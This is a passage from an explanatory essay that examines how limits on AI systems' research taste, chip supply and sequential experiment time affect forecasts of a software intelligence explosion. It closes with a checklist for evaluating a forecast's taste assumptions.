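The observed spread of human taste affects this result even if taste has no limit. According to AXRP's interview, Lifland estimates *M* partly from the gap between median and top researchers, and partly from how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range in other fields. If the real gap were 2 instead of 3.7, with luck and resources accounting for the rest, *M* would fall to about 0.13, and each doubling would take about 2.6 times as long as the last. The gap would have to be about 5.3 for *M* to equal β. Someone who thinks that people exaggerate differences in taste should therefore consider a singularity less likely, whatever they believe about the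 limit.

The condition also leaves out limits on taste, which determine how long the acceleration can last. Suppose each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and the first doubling beyond the best human takes six months. Taste would reach ten times the best human's level after about 14 months and 1,000 times after about 19. If taste could only reach twice the best human's level, it would stop improving after six months, before any acceleration was visible. From then on, each tenfold gain in software would take about twice as long as the last, unless the company got more chips or improved its research in some other way.

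The effect of a limit on taste depends on whether AI systems reach it before or after superintelligence. In the model, a superintelligent AI researcher has about 14 times the best human's taste (3.7 squared). AI systems would reach a limit of 1,000 times long after that milestone, so it would affect only how far progress went. A limit of 10 times would stop them just short of the milestone, and a limit of 2 times would stop them far short. They could still outperform every human researcher by working faster and in greater numbers, but a forecast that depended on the higher level of taste would be wrong.

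In the model, AI can reach superintelligence without a singularity, because the supply of chips keeps growing. In the median simulation, superintelligence arrives about five years after AI fully automates coding. Lifland told AXRP that his own median was two years and his 80th percentile about ten. He also said nobody had publicly studied how fast AI systems gain taste as they become more capable. The tests of research taste from 2026 have begun to measure this, but they cover only small experiments.

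### Limits from scarce chips

Lifland expects very fast progress to come mostly from taste, because a shortage of chips soon limits the gains from coding. He recalled that the speed-up from unlimited coding labour in his model was about 15 times.

More chips can make up for limited taste, but it takes a lot of them. At the AI Futures Model's default settings, once coding is plentiful, doubling the chips for experiments raises throughput by only about 57%. Matching a doubling of taste takes about 2.9 times as many chips, and matching a tenfold improvement takes about 35 times as many. A limit on taste therefore makes progress depend more on how quickly companies can build data centres, but it doesn't stop progress as long as they keep building them.

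Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* describes a model in which the supply of chips for experiments stays constant and cognitive labour grows in proportion to the quality of AI software. In such a model, an AI company can gain research labour by running more copies of its AI, even if the copies' taste never improves. Greenblatt's reply, *On the Possibility of a Tastularity*, estimates how much better taste might add. If software improves tenfold, he would expect the value of AI research labour to rise by something like 10^1.3, or about 20 times, instead of 10. If taste had a low limit, that figure would eventually fall back towards 10.

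METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't distinguish research taste from software engineering. It projects that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even if superhuman taste never arrives. Proving that taste has a low limit would therefore not refute every forecast of fast progress. But the model can't be used to estimate what better taste would add, so its projection doesn't show that taste is unimportant.

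A limit on how good AI software can become is different from a limit on taste, which determines how much research it takes to reach that limit. GATE, an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, caps the efficiency of AI software at 10,000 times today's level by default, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. An earlier model by Tom Davidson sets the cap at a trillion.

### Limits from work that must happen in order

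A company with unlimited chips would still have to wait for its experiments. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that some calculations in training depend on earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, makes each one finish sooner. Researchers must also divide up the work, avoid repeating each other's experiments and combine what they learn. He argues that existing growth models are wrong to assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are.

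The pace of research after automation therefore depends on how quickly people and AI systems improve the tools for working in parallel. If the tools improve as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, research accelerates as in the usual models. If they improve more slowly than that supply grows but faster than technology in general, research accelerates less sharply. If they only keep up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

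Trammell treats better taste as a separate way to speed up research. Suppose a question takes ten rounds of experiments, each lasting two weeks and depending on the one before. A million extra AI researchers could not shorten the rounds if the training runs themselves take two weeks. But a researcher whose taste let her settle the question in five rounds would finish in ten weeks instead of twenty. Kokotajlo and Lifland also argue that better choices can reduce the number of times a slow step has to happen, in response to people who say that any step automation can't speed up must limit the whole process.

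The time each experiment takes also limits what taste can achieve. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's description of a typical month, each team does about one small training run a week, or roughly 50 a year. At a speed-up of 50, the company would have to make a year's progress in about a week, so a team would have to learn as much from one such run as it used to learn from 50. At a speed-up of 2,000, the company would have less than four and a half hours to make a year's progress. That would require much shorter experiments, or an AI that could learn nearly everything it needed from old results. Kokotajlo thinks an AI with enough taste could do the latter.

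The waiting time may therefore limit the speed-up before taste reaches its own limit. Kokotajlo has said he wants to think more about this, because the AI Futures Model assumes that the supply of chips for experiments will be the main constraint. The problem would mostly disappear if experiments could run in an hour without losing much information. It would help to know how small and short an experiment can be and still predict results at full scale.

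### Judging a forecast's taste assumption

These checks work for any forecast that gives AI systems better taste than humans:

1. Find out what the forecaster means by taste and what the baseline is. Ten times the median researcher's taste is only about three times the best researcher's if the gap between them is 3.25.
2. Work out how much taste the forecast needs by the date or milestone that matters. The AI 2027 forecast needs about 80 times the best human's taste, although its authors claim room for at least 1,000.
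3. Trace the number back to its evidence. If it comes from differences between people, ask how many people gave an opinion, and whether anyone has separated taste from luck, resources and reputation.
4. Measure how far the forecast goes beyond the data. If it extends a human trend to 9 standard deviations, treat the result as a guess even if the trend fits well up to 3.
5. If the gain comes from choosing better experiments, check that the forecast allows for enough candidates. Beating a random pick a thousandfold takes at least 1,000 of them.
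6. Rerun the forecast with limits of 1, 2, 10 and 100 times the best human's taste. If the conclusion survives a limit of 2, there is little need to argue about the exact value.
7. Calculate how many experiments would have to finish one after another in the time available, and check that they would fit.
8. Look for gains that appear twice. For example, a forecaster may count stopping bad runs early as better taste and then count the chips it frees as extra computing power.
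9. Ask what evidence would make the forecaster lower the limit. A good answer would name a test, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments, and a score at which better models would have to level off.
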